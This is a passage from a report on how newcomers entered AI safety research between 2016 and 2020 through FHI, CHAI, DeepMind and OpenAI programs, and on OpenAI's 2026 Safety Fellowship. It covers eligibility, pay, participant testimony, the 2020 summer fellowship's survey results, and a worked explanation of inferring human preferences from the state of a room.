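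Applying was much simpler than for the RSP. Candidates sent a CV and a short statement of interest, including their experience with machine learning and programming. They needed a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field, and research experience was desirable but not necessary. FHI had few places, so it asked for permission to share applications with partner organizations and encouraged candidates to look at jobs there.

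Past interns had worked on a software library for inverse reinforcement learning, on agents that learn with the help of a human teacher, and on active learning, in which the learner chooses what information to ask for. FHI cited several papers as examples of the research it meant, including the one from OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human choices between pairs of video clips, and another on having a person step in during training to stop an agent's dangerous actions. This was practical machine learning, closer to Amodei's approach at OpenAI than to macrostrategy or MIRI's mathematics.

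The bar for interns may have been higher than the call suggests. The Future of Humanity Institute mentioned in an advertisement for an AI safety researcher that it supervised internships for "top PhD students in machine learning." It also said that three researchers besides Bostrom were working on technical safety. Three people with their own research can't supervise many interns at once, and CHAI, with about 25 doctoral students, had far more room to take a chance on beginners.

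The Future of Humanity Institute's undated list, *Open Positions at FHI*, includes an AI Alignment Fellowship but not the internship. The fellowship, which may have been the internship's successor, was for visits of three months or more to work on the theory or design of AI that follows human aims. A separate three-month fellowship covered AI governance. FHI also occasionally took academic visitors for a few days to a year if one of its researchers was keen to host them.

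### The DPhil scholarships

For people who already knew what they wanted to study, FHI offered doctoral scholarships, up to eight of them in the first year. The University of Oxford told applicants to apply first to one of its departments by the usual January deadline. Once departments had made their offers, FHI invited recommended candidates to fill in a second application. FHI could therefore choose only among people an Oxford department had already accepted, whereas in applications to the RSP a good list of questions could make up for a thin academic record. When it opened applications, FHI specified that the scholarships were only for incoming students, which excluded anyone already partway through an Oxford doctorate.

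The scholarships paid less than a research scholar's post but lasted longer. Live Forever Club's *DPhil Scholarships available at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2019), a summary of the notice for the next round, lists full university fees and at least £19,000 a year for living expenses. That minimum is a little under 60% of the lowest senior scholar salary, although UK students don't normally pay income tax on such grants. Overseas students were eligible.

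Open Philanthropy again provided the funding. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records a grant of $939,263 from February 2020, a figure it updated that October, but doesn't give the number of students. Eight students on the minimum allowance for three years would have cost about $557,000 at that spring's exchange rate, which leaves roughly $16,000 per student per year for fees. So the grant could have covered about as many places as FHI had advertised for the first year, but fewer if most of the students paid overseas fees or took four years.

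The University of Oxford had named computer science, economics, international relations, mathematics, philosophy and public policy as examples of subjects the students might come from. Sandberg remembers scholars in law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology as well. It is unclear how many of the scholars worked on AI, or how many of the first eight places FHI filled.

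## What DeepMind and OpenAI offered, from job notices and staff advice

Neither company seems to have advertised a separate safety internship between 2016 and 2020. DeepMind's safety team did take interns in those years, and at least two members of OpenAI's safety team taught or mentored people who had come in through general programs. Much less information survives about how people got these positions than about the Oxford routes, and almost none of it dates from before 2018.

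### DeepMind's safety interns

The clearest evidence of internships comes from footnotes in papers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending the method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, so that trained agents would help people judge tasks too complex to judge alone. David Krueger, from the Montreal research institute Mila, did his work on the paper as a DeepMind intern. Siddharth Reddy of UC Berkeley was also a DeepMind intern when he worked on *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019). Its method generated imaginary behavior for a user to judge, so that an agent could learn what was unsafe without doing it first.

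Both interns worked on Jan Leike's main research topic, and Leike co-authored their work. The footnotes don't show how they applied, what DeepMind paid them or how many other interns joined the team but never published.

On a Future of Life Institute podcast in December 2019, Leike mentioned research internships for people early in a PhD and invited interested listeners to contact the team. Applicants may still have had to go through the company's ordinary recruitment.

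The best first-hand account of that recruitment comes from Richard Everett, who interned on subjects other than safety. DeepMind interviewed him for *My journey from DeepMind intern to mentor*, apparently in 2022. He first applied in 2016, early in his PhD, and went through several interviews without getting an offer. He applied again a year later and got the internship, which led to a full-time job. On his form he had named the researchers he most wanted to work with, and after a technical interview he discussed possible projects with them. A student interested in safety could presumably have named Leike or one of his colleagues. Everett prepared by reviewing first-year mathematics, statistics and computer science, and by practicing coding exercises while explaining them aloud. Because this is a success story on DeepMind's own website, it is weak evidence of an applicant's usual odds.

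The first clear notice of a safety internship is DeepMind's *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)*. Applicants had to be studying for a PhD in a technical field and be free for 16 to 20 weeks during 2023, starting in any month. Interns would look for ways current and future systems might fail, and do experimental or theoretical research that fitted the team's agenda. DeepMind didn't state the salary. The requirements for engineers were much lower that year. *Research Engineer Intern 2023, London* was open to students at any level who had finished two years of a technical degree and could complete a project in Python, even if they had never studied machine learning. But that was a general internship, and DeepMind didn't promise to place interns near the safety team.

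### Leike's advice on joining the team

Leike gave his fullest advice in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode published that March. The conversation probably took place in 2017, since he called a paper from that summer recent.

He advised students to take an undergraduate degree in computer science and mathematics, choosing the harder courses, and to publish at least one paper before finishing a master's degree to show PhD admissions committees that they could do research. They should then do a PhD in machine learning, preferably with a supervisor who had time to teach rather than a famous one. He also recommended going to the big conferences, after reading the papers closely enough to ask their authors something new. He said a PhD took three or four years in Europe, usually after a master's, and five or six in the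 US. A new undergraduate following this route would therefore have needed at least eight years or so to reach DeepMind.

Leike cared more about research skills than about a PhD, and he accepted the Google Brain residency as similar experience. Research engineers, who built and tuned the models, didn't strictly need a PhD. He advised someone with a physics PhD to read up on machine learning, find an internship and publish a paper.

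Wiblin asked where people might work if they weren't ready for DeepMind. Leike suggested startups, industry postdocs and machine learning internships, and named Mila as a good place to intern. He didn't mention interning with his own team, which then had few people to supervise interns. Two years later he was inviting PhD students to get in touch.

Leike also thought that many people rushed into safety before they had learned to do research, and that those who became independent safety researchers early tended not to succeed. He thought they worried too much about spending a few years on ordinary machine learning. This is an argument against starting with a short safety program unless it also teaches general research skills. It deserves some weight because Leike was trying to hire and said the team couldn't find enough people who had the training and cared about safety. But he was describing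 what one laboratory wanted in a research scientist, and he had taken roughly this route himself, with a machine learning PhD in Australia and six months as a postdoc at FHI. Most of his advice would have been of little use to someone who wanted to work on strategy or policy.

Leike and Dario Amodei disagreed about how newcomers should test whether the work suited them. Amodei had told Wiblin that newcomers should take models from recent papers, build them quickly and see whether they enjoyed it. Leike put more emphasis on whether someone kept thinking about unsolved questions in their free time and could explain new ideas clearly. DeepMind had engineers to help build models, which may partly explain the difference.

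Hiring usually included the "DeepMind quiz," a long series of questions on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning. Leike also interviewed with all three of the company's founders, but he warned that his case was unusual because the safety team was just forming.

### OpenAI's Fellows, interns and Scholars

OpenAI published much more about its terms. In 2018 and 2019 it ran three general programs, for people at quite different stages.

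| Intake | Dates | Pay | Open to | Link to a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fellows, autumn 2018 | Six months from September 2018 | Level of selective Bay Area software internships | People moving into AI research without a formal background | Priority for those who could stay |
| Fellows, winter 2019 | 4 February to 2 August 2019 | Not stated | The same, with some research experience | Priority for those who could stay |
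| Interns, summer 2019 | At least three months from May 2019 | Not stated | Students in the final year of a PhD or undergraduate degree | Had to be free to start work within a year |
| Scholars, 2018 | Three months in summer 2018 | Stipend | People from underrepresented groups | Unknown |
| Scholars, 2019 | 1 February to 2 May 2019 | $7,500 a month | People from underrepresented groups | Guaranteed interview |
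| Scholars, 2020 | 3 February to 5 June 2020 | $8,500 a month | People from underrepresented groups | OpenAI hoped some would join |

The Fellows program had up to six places in autumn 2018. Schiavo and colleagues wanted evidence of interest in AI research, from past projects or serious self-study, and told anyone in the middle of a degree to apply for an internship instead. The existing Fellows came from genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science. Hall (2018) wrote in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that each member of that first class had gone from beginner to "core OpenAI contributor" in six months. The claim was promotional, and a physicist who had taught themselves machine learning was not a beginner in the usual sense. Still, all six had written or contributed to papers.

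OpenAI looked for interns with a strong body of scientific work, especially first-author papers, as well as engineering skill and significant contributions to open-source machine learning. Final-year undergraduates were eligible, but few of them probably had such a record. Students who applied by 2 November 2018 would hear by 21 December, after phone and on-site interviews. Later applicants had until 15 February if they still needed permission to work in the US, and until 15 March if they didn't, although OpenAI warned that it might fill the places sooner. Interns joined a team, contributed to large projects such as robotics and did some research of their own.

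Through its Scholars program, OpenAI (2018) offered six to ten stipends to people from underrepresented groups, who would study deep learning full-time, write publicly about what they learned and release an open-source project. They worked remotely from US time zones and needed US work authorization. The first class had eight members, mostly experienced software developers. One of them wrote *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018) because several people had asked the same questions about applying, and warned that the program would probably change after its first run. In 2019 OpenAI also gave Scholars $25,000 in cloud computing credits and a weekly video call with a mentor. In 2020 it kept the credits, lengthened the program to four months and described its aim as greater diversity in the whole field.

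### Which of them could lead to safety work

A newcomer could have reached OpenAI's safety team from any of these programs, but OpenAI didn't set up a program for that purpose. Its notices for interns and Fellows listed no safety track.

OpenAI's safety team grew from two people in 2017 to four subteams by April 2019, according to Irving's slides *Safety at OpenAI* (2019). "Reflection" trained systems on people's answers to questions about what is good. "Clarity" tried to interpret what neural networks compute, and "Robustness" studied what can still go wrong when the objective is right. "Foresight" studied how neural networks improve as they grow, to help predict when very capable systems might arrive.

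Foresight's subject was close to the earlier work of Sam McCandlish, one of the first Fellows. OpenAI reported that he had found a predictable trade-off between how much experience a system needs to reach a given score and how long it must train. This is the best sign that a Fellow could do research the safety team wanted, even if nobody called it safety research at the time.

Members of the safety team also helped with teaching. According to OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving mentored Dolapo Martins, one of the 2018 Scholars, though Martins didn't necessarily work on a safety problem. The 2019 Fellows and Scholars studied from OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free online course in deep reinforcement learning written mostly by Josh Achiam of the safety team. OpenAI had noticed that people who knew reinforcement learning found it easier to join in safety research. It planned a one-day workshop on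 the course for February 2019, with three hours of lectures and five of practical work, and another workshop with CHAI.

Few jobs came up. In autumn 2020 Paul Christiano advertised for engineers and researchers in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. His team of seven wanted one or two more people, and he didn't mention internships. Strong engineers with no background in machine learning could apply, but he made "no promises" about how well the team would handle their applications.

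### The company and university routes compared

For ordinary research internships, the companies asked for more than the universities did. OpenAI wanted first-author papers, and DeepMind's safety team wanted people already doing a PhD. The Future of Humanity Institute didn't require research experience of its safety interns, and by 2020 CHAI was taking undergraduates. OpenAI's Fellows program was an exception among the companies. A physicist or geneticist with no machine learning papers probably had a better chance there than at DeepMind, though it had only about six places.

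The companies probably paid better too, but their only firm figures are for OpenAI's Scholars. In 2019 OpenAI paid them 50% more a month than CHAI paid its Berkeley interns in 2023. FHI's senior research scholars, many of whom had PhDs, started at about £2,700 a month in 2019, or roughly $3,500. OpenAI's Fellows presumably earned at least as much as its Scholars. DeepMind's pay for interns is unknown.

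The gap in computing power was larger. A Scholar's cloud credits were worth more than the full pay for an internship at CHAI in 2023. But the gap may not have mattered much for safety research at first. Krueger's paper with Leike set out a research plan, and Reddy's experiments used handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, all of which a university group could have run. By late 2020 the gap mattered a lot, because Christiano's team was retraining GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and a student in Berkeley or Oxford could not do that.

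Interns at the universities had more freedom to choose a topic, at least in the early years. CHAI let its first interns pursue their own projects, and FHI's research scholars could study almost anything. DeepMind expected its 2023 safety interns to fit the team's agenda, but by then most CHAI interns were joining projects their mentors had thought of, so the difference had narrowed. Fellows at OpenAI wrote their own proposals, and Everett said interns on his DeepMind team developed projects jointly with staff.

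Someone who mainly wanted a job had good reason to choose a company. OpenAI hired the whole autumn 2018 class of Fellows, and it accepted only interns who would soon be free to work. CHAI could offer its interns publications and references for a PhD, but it had few research jobs. But a job at OpenAI could easily be in robotics, so a newcomer set on safety was more likely to work on it by spending a summer with a CHAI doctoral student.

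### The companies in 2026

OpenAI now has a program specifically for safety, but its fellows work outside the company. OpenAI (2026) announced the Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and the first group is now a little past halfway. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor. They can work remotely or from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It accepts applicants from social science and cybersecurity as well as computer science, and prioritizes research ability over credentials.

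Fellows receive credits for using OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems. This is the biggest change from 2018, when Fellows and interns were part of research teams. OpenAI also didn't mention a possible job afterward.

TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* criticized the program for keeping safety research outside the company instead of rebuilding it inside, where OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team that February. The point about access is fair, but OpenAI still has a sizable safety staff, some of whom take on newcomers through MATS, the larger mentoring program. MATS's undated page *OpenAI Safety Team* lists 18 OpenAI employees as possible mentors. Most of their fellows would join a mentor's existing research, such as work on an automatic reviewer that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for extra permissions. MATS advises applicants that overlap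 with one or two mentors matters more than broad interest, much as it did for applicants to CHAI.

It is unclear whether DeepMind still takes safety interns. The only later evidence is Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form*, which is undated but uses the name the company adopted in 2023. The form is for bachelor's, master's and PhD students interested in doing research in London on machine learning, safety, security and privacy. The 2023 internship was open to a narrower group, PhD students only, but the form was meant to measure interest and didn't offer any places.

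## What participants said, from testimony and one survey

Oxford's research scholars left the largest collection of first-hand views. In August 2020 Rose Hadshar, the RSP's project manager, published answers from about 11 of the 19 scholars in *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*. It groups short, anonymous quotations under questions such as what the scholars liked most and which problems they had faced. Readers can't count how many scholars held a given view because the answers aren't linked to each other, and the same person may have both praised the programme's freedom and complained about it.

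### Freedom on the Research Scholars Programme

Scholars mentioned freedom more than anything else. One liked "the near-total freedom" best, and another doubted that any other job would have left so much time for their own projects. One scholar used this freedom to fly to the US every few weeks in some quarters for conferences and workshops, and at other times mostly walked in Christ Church Meadow, thought and drew on whiteboards. Another split the week between FHI's office and Oxford's libraries.

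Several participants joined to change direction. One had led research at an effective altruism organization and wanted to do research themselves, but didn't know in which area. Another hoped to sort out their career plans and health, and to learn what kinds of research they were good at. A scholar who used the time to get established in a new field called joining the best career decision available at that point.

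Scholars also valued the people they met. They got project ideas from conversations at FHI, and one credited the program with introducing "a dozen of my favorite people." Someone used to the corporate world was surprised by how openly colleagues talked about their motives and state of mind. One respondent had met many great people but felt that the program had helped much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with their career or their ability to do good. FHI had mainly hoped for the latter, though such effects can take years to appear.

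The most detailed complaint came from a scholar with a master's degree in mathematics, who had expected to cope well because the thesis had involved little supervision. But in mathematics the scholar had years of experience, peers who helped judge the work and a supervisor who had suggested which theorem to aim for. It was also clear what counted as success, because a proof was either valid or not. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often lacked the experience to tell whether a paper was good, whether progress was fast enough or whether to try something else. People who do well in a mature field can easily miss how much their independence depends on standards that others have already set.

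Others mentioned the lack of oversight more briefly. Some also had trouble protecting their research time from interesting conversations, reading groups and colleagues' drafts. One scholar thought talks and seminars had hurt their productivity, especially in the first year.

Specialists felt the shortage of senior people most. One of the few philosophers was sometimes academically isolated and wanted more guidance in philosophy. A scholar from a different specialty agreed, and thought anyone hoping to go deep into a narrow area would have the same problem. A third, who wrote code and blog posts instead of academic papers, felt somewhat apart from the rest of FHI. Others missed working toward a common goal in a close team, and one found Oxford itself isolating. Some of this was probably unavoidable, because FHI let people choose almost any subject and could not employ a senior expert in each.

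Scholars could get some of this teaching elsewhere in the university. The director, Cotton-Barratt (2020), said in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, that they could generally attend Oxford lectures, but without academic credit, and that they might not be able to join the accompanying classes. Cotton-Barratt also thought that people often learn more from several strong mentors than from one, and saw good reasons to spend part of a career with leading experts outside effective altruism. Several scholars had already worked elsewhere, and Cotton-Barratt thought they were benefiting from it.

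One scholar reported less outside contact, with fewer talks given and conferences attended than in the previous two years at another organization, and concluded that scholars needed a strong drive of their own to seek people out. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt, the director, to imagine that the RSP had turned out to have no impact. Cotton-Barratt suggested two possible reasons, both close to the scholars' complaints: normal academic pressures might be surprisingly good for motivation, or the program might be fostering a community that looked inward too much.

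Hadshar wrote that scholars struggling with the freedom could talk to their project supervisors, the director, a project manager or each other, and that FHI could arrange coaching and other outside support. At least one scholar found their advisory board very useful for choosing projects and making longer-term plans. A supervisor who knew the new field would probably have helped the mathematician more than coaching, if one could be found.

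### Who collected the answers, and when

The answers came from current or recent FHI employees, and Hadshar published them just as FHI opened applications for the third cohort. Hadshar lightly edited some answers and dropped questions that had few responses or seemed unlikely to help readers. About eight scholars don't appear. Any of this could have made the results look more favourable, and Hadshar warned that the sample probably wasn't representative.

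However, Hadshar also asked directly about problems and dislikes, and published some sharp replies. FHI had far more applicants than places, so it had little need to attract more people and good reason to discourage those who would be unhappy. The complaints therefore deserve more trust than the praise, since the scholars and their manager had little to gain from inventing them, but it is unknown how common they were. The program's managers also surveyed scholars privately, but Cotton-Barratt did not plan to publish the results because so few people had taken part that their privacy would be hard to protect.

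An outside researcher who worked with several scholars thought some benefits would become obvious only later, and predicted in a comment that in five years former scholars would value the prestige of the post and the network it had given them. Hadshar agreed that much of the value would come afterward, but was quite uncertain how large it would be. The prediction about the network assumed that the program would keep growing, but FHI closed less than four years later.

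### Accounts from interns

Interns left much less testimony. CHAI's January 2019 notice included one comment, by Matthew Rahtz, who said the internship "makes you question beliefs you didn't realize were there to be questioned." Rahtz left with a very different view of which research was valuable and where the field stood. CHAI chose this comment for a congratulatory notice, and it doesn't mention supervision or daily work. But someone who had no host organization to please later described a similar change at much greater length.

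In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda describes three consecutive internships he did in a year out after his undergraduate degree. He did mathematical and theoretical safety work at FHI, experimental machine learning on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and experimental interpretability work at CHAI. He counts all three as AI safety internships, although fairness and bias are fairly different from the extreme risks that most concerned FHI.

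Before that year, Nanda had felt that he could not take a permanent job until he had decided for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help most. This seemed impossible because experts disagreed, and the stress almost made him give up on the field. He also had a safe alternative in quantitative finance, which he expected to enjoy. The internships lowered the stakes, because he could spend a year or two on safety and still go back to finance.

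During the year, Nanda tried to ask every researcher he met how their work would matter, and often repeated the argument in his own words to find out what he had misunderstood. A researcher at OpenAI reassured him by admitting that they had started without clear views and formed them gradually by doing research around other researchers. By the end of the year Nanda had several job offers, and he chose one in interpretability without being sure it was the best option.

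Nanda came to think that a mentor's main job is to give a beginner a way of thinking about a problem. The beginner uses it to make the many small decisions that research requires, and slowly absorbs and adds to it. The mathematician at Oxford had lacked much the same help. But Nanda's example of this kind of mentoring comes from his later job, and he writes little about how any of the three hosts supervised him.

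80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had connected Nanda with technical safety researchers and helped him find the internship at FHI. It says the three placements helped him see himself in a long-term career in safety research. The organization had an interest in the story because it had advised him, but its account agrees with Nanda's own. The larger problem with this evidence is that Nanda stayed in the field, and someone who tried the same internships and then went into finance would have much less reason to write about them.

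Rachum, one month into a CHAI internship in 2025, was enjoying sharing an office after three years of working alone. Direct testimony from OpenAI's Fellows is harder to find. Schiavo and colleagues reported that all six people in the autumn 2018 class had finished a project on a new research idea while working within one of the company's teams, and that expertise in fields such as classical music and statistics had proved useful. Their report was an OpenAI post that described people the company had just hired and invited applications for the next class.

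### The summer fellowship before 2020

FHI's Summer Research Fellowship grew out of a similar program at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. CEA's fellowship lasted six weeks in 2018 and eight weeks in 2019, when it accepted 11 of about 90 applicants. Fellows found it too short in both years.

*My experience on a summer research programme* (Sevilla, 2019) describes that second summer. Sevilla was finishing a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science, and applied on someone's recommendation after being rejected by a similar program. The application consisted of a CV, a research proposal that applicants did not have to carry out, and a 20-minute interview. Sevilla thought the interviewers wanted to know how applicants approached independent research, whether they shared the aims of effective altruism and whether they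 would fit in.

Fellows had individual mentors and a weekly meeting where they reported progress and took turns presenting. Sevilla also arranged a daily ten-minute talk with the mentor. Most fellows spent the first weeks choosing one project and then studied it in depth, while Sevilla wrote several short pieces on different subjects. Not everyone finished with something written. Sevilla applied for seven grants and jobs during the summer, and one application led to a grant for further research. Sevilla gained contacts and research habits, but felt the main benefit was a better idea of whether research was the right career, because the fellowship was a trial long enough to be realistic but short enough to be safe.

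Two readers were less enthusiastic. One suggested in the comments that internships outside effective altruism might offer more training, better supervision, and a network more useful to someone with academic ambitions. The other worried that students would give up better options for an unpaid program with little supervision that didn't normally lead to a job, though this reader's information was a year or two old.

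Max Daniel, who had directed the 2019 program with Hadshar, replied in detail. As a fellow in 2018, Daniel had often felt lonely and isolated and wanted more supervision on one of two projects. That was one reason each 2019 fellow got a mentor. The organizers did pay the 2019 fellows, except for a very few whom they couldn't pay for legal reasons. But ten of the 11 ended the summer with no more savings than they started with, and three of those had less. Daniel thought the program was much less accessible than it should be to people with little money.

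The lack of job offers was deliberate. Daniel thought fellows could be more open with each other if nobody was assessing them for a job. Daniel would also have liked to spend a few weeks at FHI or CEA before deciding whether to accept a two-year place on the RSP. At least one fellow in 2019 used the summer to decide against a job at an effective altruism organization. Even so, Daniel would have advised a friend who was considering only this program to look outside the movement as well. That concession from a director makes the rest of the reply more believable.

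### The 2020 fellowship

CEA wanted to stop running the program, so Hadshar and Eliana Lorch organized the next one at FHI. They opened applications on 19 February 2020, shortly before the pandemic forced them to plan a remote version. Neither was excited about running it remotely, and they thought it might be awkward and unproductive.

Applicants sent a CV and a research proposal, which again wasn't binding. The organizers interviewed about 50 of the roughly 300 applicants and accepted 27, or 9%, compared with 12% in 2019. According to FHI's applicant page, *Summer Research Fellowship*, selectors looked for good judgment about which directions to pursue, clear thinking, the ability to work independently, and ideas relevant to the long-term future. They considered people at every academic stage, from before university to after a doctorate.

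Over the six weeks, 18 volunteer mentors advised 24 of the fellows, usually for 30 to 60 minutes a week. The other three fellows had no formal mentor. The mentors came from FHI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and two other research centers. The organizers found mentors more easily than they had expected, and knew of at least ten more people who would probably have helped if a fellow had been working on the right topic.

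Thirteen fellows worked on AI governance, including the supply of semiconductor experts and the relationship between AI and military power. Five worked on macrostrategy, four on biosecurity and two on other policy questions. Only three worked on technical AI safety. The organizers didn't break the survey results down by subject, so it's hard to tell from them how well this format suited technical newcomers.

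### How fellows rated it

The organizers asked every fellow to fill in a feedback form at the end. Fellows rated how much better or worse they felt about the fellowship than about what they would have done otherwise, and the average was 8.58 out of 10. They also rated how strongly they would recommend the program to a friend with a similar background, and the average was 8.89. One fellow gave the lowest answer to both questions, a 5 and a 2, and nobody else gave less than 7 to the second.

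These scores are high, but to answer the first question, participants had to compare the summer they had just had with one they could only imagine. The pandemic had also made many of the alternatives worse in 2020. The 2019 fellows had answered the same question. Ten of the 11 gave a 9 or 10, and the other gave an 8. Their average was at least 8.9, so the larger remote program probably did slightly worse by this measure.

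Fellows also rated each part of the program as harmful (−1), roughly neutral (0), valuable (1) or very valuable (2).

| Part of the fellowship | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Mentoring | 1.73 |
| Introductions to FHI researchers and others | 1.67 |
| Weekly one-to-one with another fellow | 1.44 |
| One-to-ones with the organizers | 1.38 |
| Social events | 1.32 |
| FHI's regular talks and seminars | 1.29 |
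| Career planning workshop | 1.25 |
| Talks arranged specially for fellows | 1.08 |
| Final presentations | 1.00 |
| Weekly check-in groups | 0.81 |
| Five-minute talks in the second week | 0.76 |
| Shared online office | 0.06 |

The four highest scores all went to individual conversations. Mentoring averaged 1.73, the score it would get if nearly three-quarters of the fellows called it very valuable and the rest called it valuable. On the same scale, the 2019 fellows' answers average 1.55, but with only 11 people, one changed answer could erase the difference. Group activities scored lower. The organizers put a good deal of work into about 14 special talks, which fellows liked slightly less than the seminars FHI was holding anyway. The online office may even have done harm by getting in the way of livelier spaces that fellows were trying to set up themselves.

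Eight fellows would have liked a mentor with more expertise in their subject, and four wanted more management or structure. Most of the eight still gave their mentors top marks, so the organizers decided that subject expertise was desirable but not essential. Daniel's view in 2019 was slightly different: he thought mentors who knew the subject were a much "safer bet." Fellows can be very happy with a mentor without knowing what a specialist would have taught them. The RSP's philosopher, who had up to two years to notice what was missing, is probably a better judge of that than someone who had six weeks.

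The organizers also asked fellows how many people they knew who had spent more time than they had on questions about the long-term future and whom they would feel comfortable asking for advice. The median fellow had known five such people beforehand and met another six through the program. Nine fellows gained significant knowledge of these questions, and eight gained significant research skills, mostly those with little previous experience. The last two counts partly reflect the organizers' own impressions.

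Four fellows became more likely to do further study, and four became clearer about what to work on in a degree. One found paid work with their mentor, and another received two grants. Two turned away from research careers, which counts as a success for a program meant to help people choose, if they were right that research didn't suit them.

Fellows and mentors again wanted more time. When fellows were asked to divide the program's value among the six weeks, they gave each week between 14% and 17% on average, which the organizers took as a sign that the benefits were not declining. This is weak evidence, because people who can't remember which week helped most will tend to divide the value evenly. The organizers thought six weeks was a little short for a research project but long enough for most of what they cared about, namely contacts, skills and better career decisions.

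### Mental health

Fifteen of the 27 fellows reported some mental health difficulty during the fellowship, and the organizers judged three cases significant. Four of the 15 said the fellowship had contributed to their difficulties. Two of them blamed open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success, one blamed imposter syndrome (the feeling of not deserving one's place), and one blamed working across time zones. Twelve of the 15, including three of these four, said the fellowship had also supported them, mostly through conversations.

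It is hard to tell how bad this is, because the question covered difficulties of any size, everyone was working remotely in the first summer of the pandemic, and there was no comparison group. The four cases are more informative because the fellows named a cause. Two of these fellows had the problem the research scholars had described, of not knowing what would count as doing well. A good mentor can help with this, but so can telling people in advance. The organizers did explain that several outcomes would count as success, but only after the program had begun, and they later wished they had done it earlier.

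Two fellows sometimes felt unwelcome, one of them in conversations about effective altruism where the others had more background. Two felt isolated at times. Most comments on the culture were still positive, and several fellows credited the organizers' openness.

### The cost per fellow

The organizers estimated how much time the program had taken:

- about 280 hours for the two organizers
- about 170 hours for the mentors
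- perhaps 100 hours of conversations between FHI researchers and fellows
- 110 to 130 hours of administration
- 40 to 60 hours for about 20 people at FHI who helped review applications
- 4 to 20 hours for people who commented on the plans.

The total is 704 to 760 hours, or 26 to 28 per fellow. If fellows worked full-time, they worked about nine hours for each hour other people spent supporting them. Fellows also received stipends, but the organizers didn't publish the amount. The hours are rough estimates because neither organizer had tracked their time, but the estimate for mentors is about what weekly 45-minute meetings and some preparation would take.

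Choosing the fellows took the organizers a surprisingly long time, about three weeks, compared with two and a half weeks for running the program. Selection took at least 160 hours, including the reviewers' time but excluding administration. Most of that time was spent on applicants who weren't accepted, though Sevilla believed applicants learned something from writing a proposal.

The larger 2020 group was more efficient to run, taking about ten hours of the organizers' time per fellow. CEA's 2019 program had taken about 200 hours for 11 fellows, or 18 hours per fellow. The reduction may also have been a drawback, since the 2020 fellows got less of the organizers' attention.

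Mentors seemed satisfied with the arrangement. They rated mentoring 7.2 out of 10 compared with what they would otherwise have done, and none rated it below 6. One mentor had a fellow working on a project the mentor would otherwise have wanted to do personally, and estimated that the fellow's time on it was worth nearly as much as their own. Most mentors got smaller benefits, such as practice at mentoring or some new knowledge.

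### The organizers' verdict

Hadshar and Lorch thought the fellowship was "pretty clearly net positive" but not clearly an outstanding success. At the same stage in 2019, they could point to proportionally more clear successes. They suggested that the smaller 2019 group might have received more help per person, or that its organizers might have known the fellows well enough to notice how they were developing. Remote work could also have made the fellowship less valuable, and with numbers this small the difference could be luck.

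They admitted that their results probably leaned positive. They had not considered how to encourage criticism, for instance by letting fellows answer anonymously or send feedback to someone else. Fellows had reason to be polite, because they were commenting on people who might later recommend them for jobs, and eleven had mentors who intended to talk to them about their careers in future. The ranking of the program's parts is probably more reliable than the overall scores, since a fellow could rate the online office poorly without offending a mentor.

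The organizers expected most of the benefits to appear later and planned to survey the fellows again after six months and possibly after two years. Those surveys would have been due in early 2021 and the summer of 2022, but neither seems to have been published. FHI did not open the fellowship for applications in 2021.

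## What interns and scholars produced, from their papers

Papers are better evidence of research quality than feedback forms, which record only how people felt about a program. Each of the four hosts has at least one piece of work by a newcomer whose position is reasonably certain. Two of the pieces are algorithms tested on small problems, and the other two are theory with almost no experiments.

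### Inferring preferences from an unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) proposed a way for a robot to learn what people want by observing the state of the room it starts in. Rohin Shah of Berkeley and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Amsterdam contributed equally. Krasheninnikov and a co-author, Jordan Alexander of Stanford, did the work at Berkeley, and CHAI lists both among its interns from 2017 and 2018.

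People giving instructions usually say what they want done but forget to mention most of what they want left alone. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase in its path. A robot programmed only to reach the door would walk over the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for a while, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't mind breaking it, she might well have done so by now. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she cares about it, which the robot can use without asking her.

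To turn this into an algorithm, let s₀ be the state the robot finds, and let f(s) be a list of a state's features, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward for a state is θ · f(s), where θ is the list of weights she puts on the features. The robot has to estimate θ. It assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, the model of imperfect choice that another CHAI intern studied in 2020. She takes action a in state s with probability

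π(a | s, θ) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b),

where Q(s, a) is roughly the total reward she can expect after that action. The robot also knows how actions change the world, so for any θ it can calculate the probability of each possible history τ of Alice's behavior. It saw only the final state, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end there, and looks for the weights that make the total as large as possible:

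p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ), summing over histories τ that end in s₀

θ* = argmax_θ ln p(s₀ | θ)

If Alice dislikes broken vases, nearly all her likely histories leave the vase intact. If she doesn't care, many of them leave it broken, so the intact vase the robot found is less likely. A preference about carpets makes little difference, because walking on a carpet leaves no trace. The robot then adds the inferred weights to a multiple of the instructed ones and acts on the sum.

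Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small simulated worlds. In the first, the robot only followed its instructions. In the second, it was also penalized for any change to the features it had found at the start. In the third, it was penalized for making states of the world harder to reach, for instance by breaking something that couldn't be repaired.

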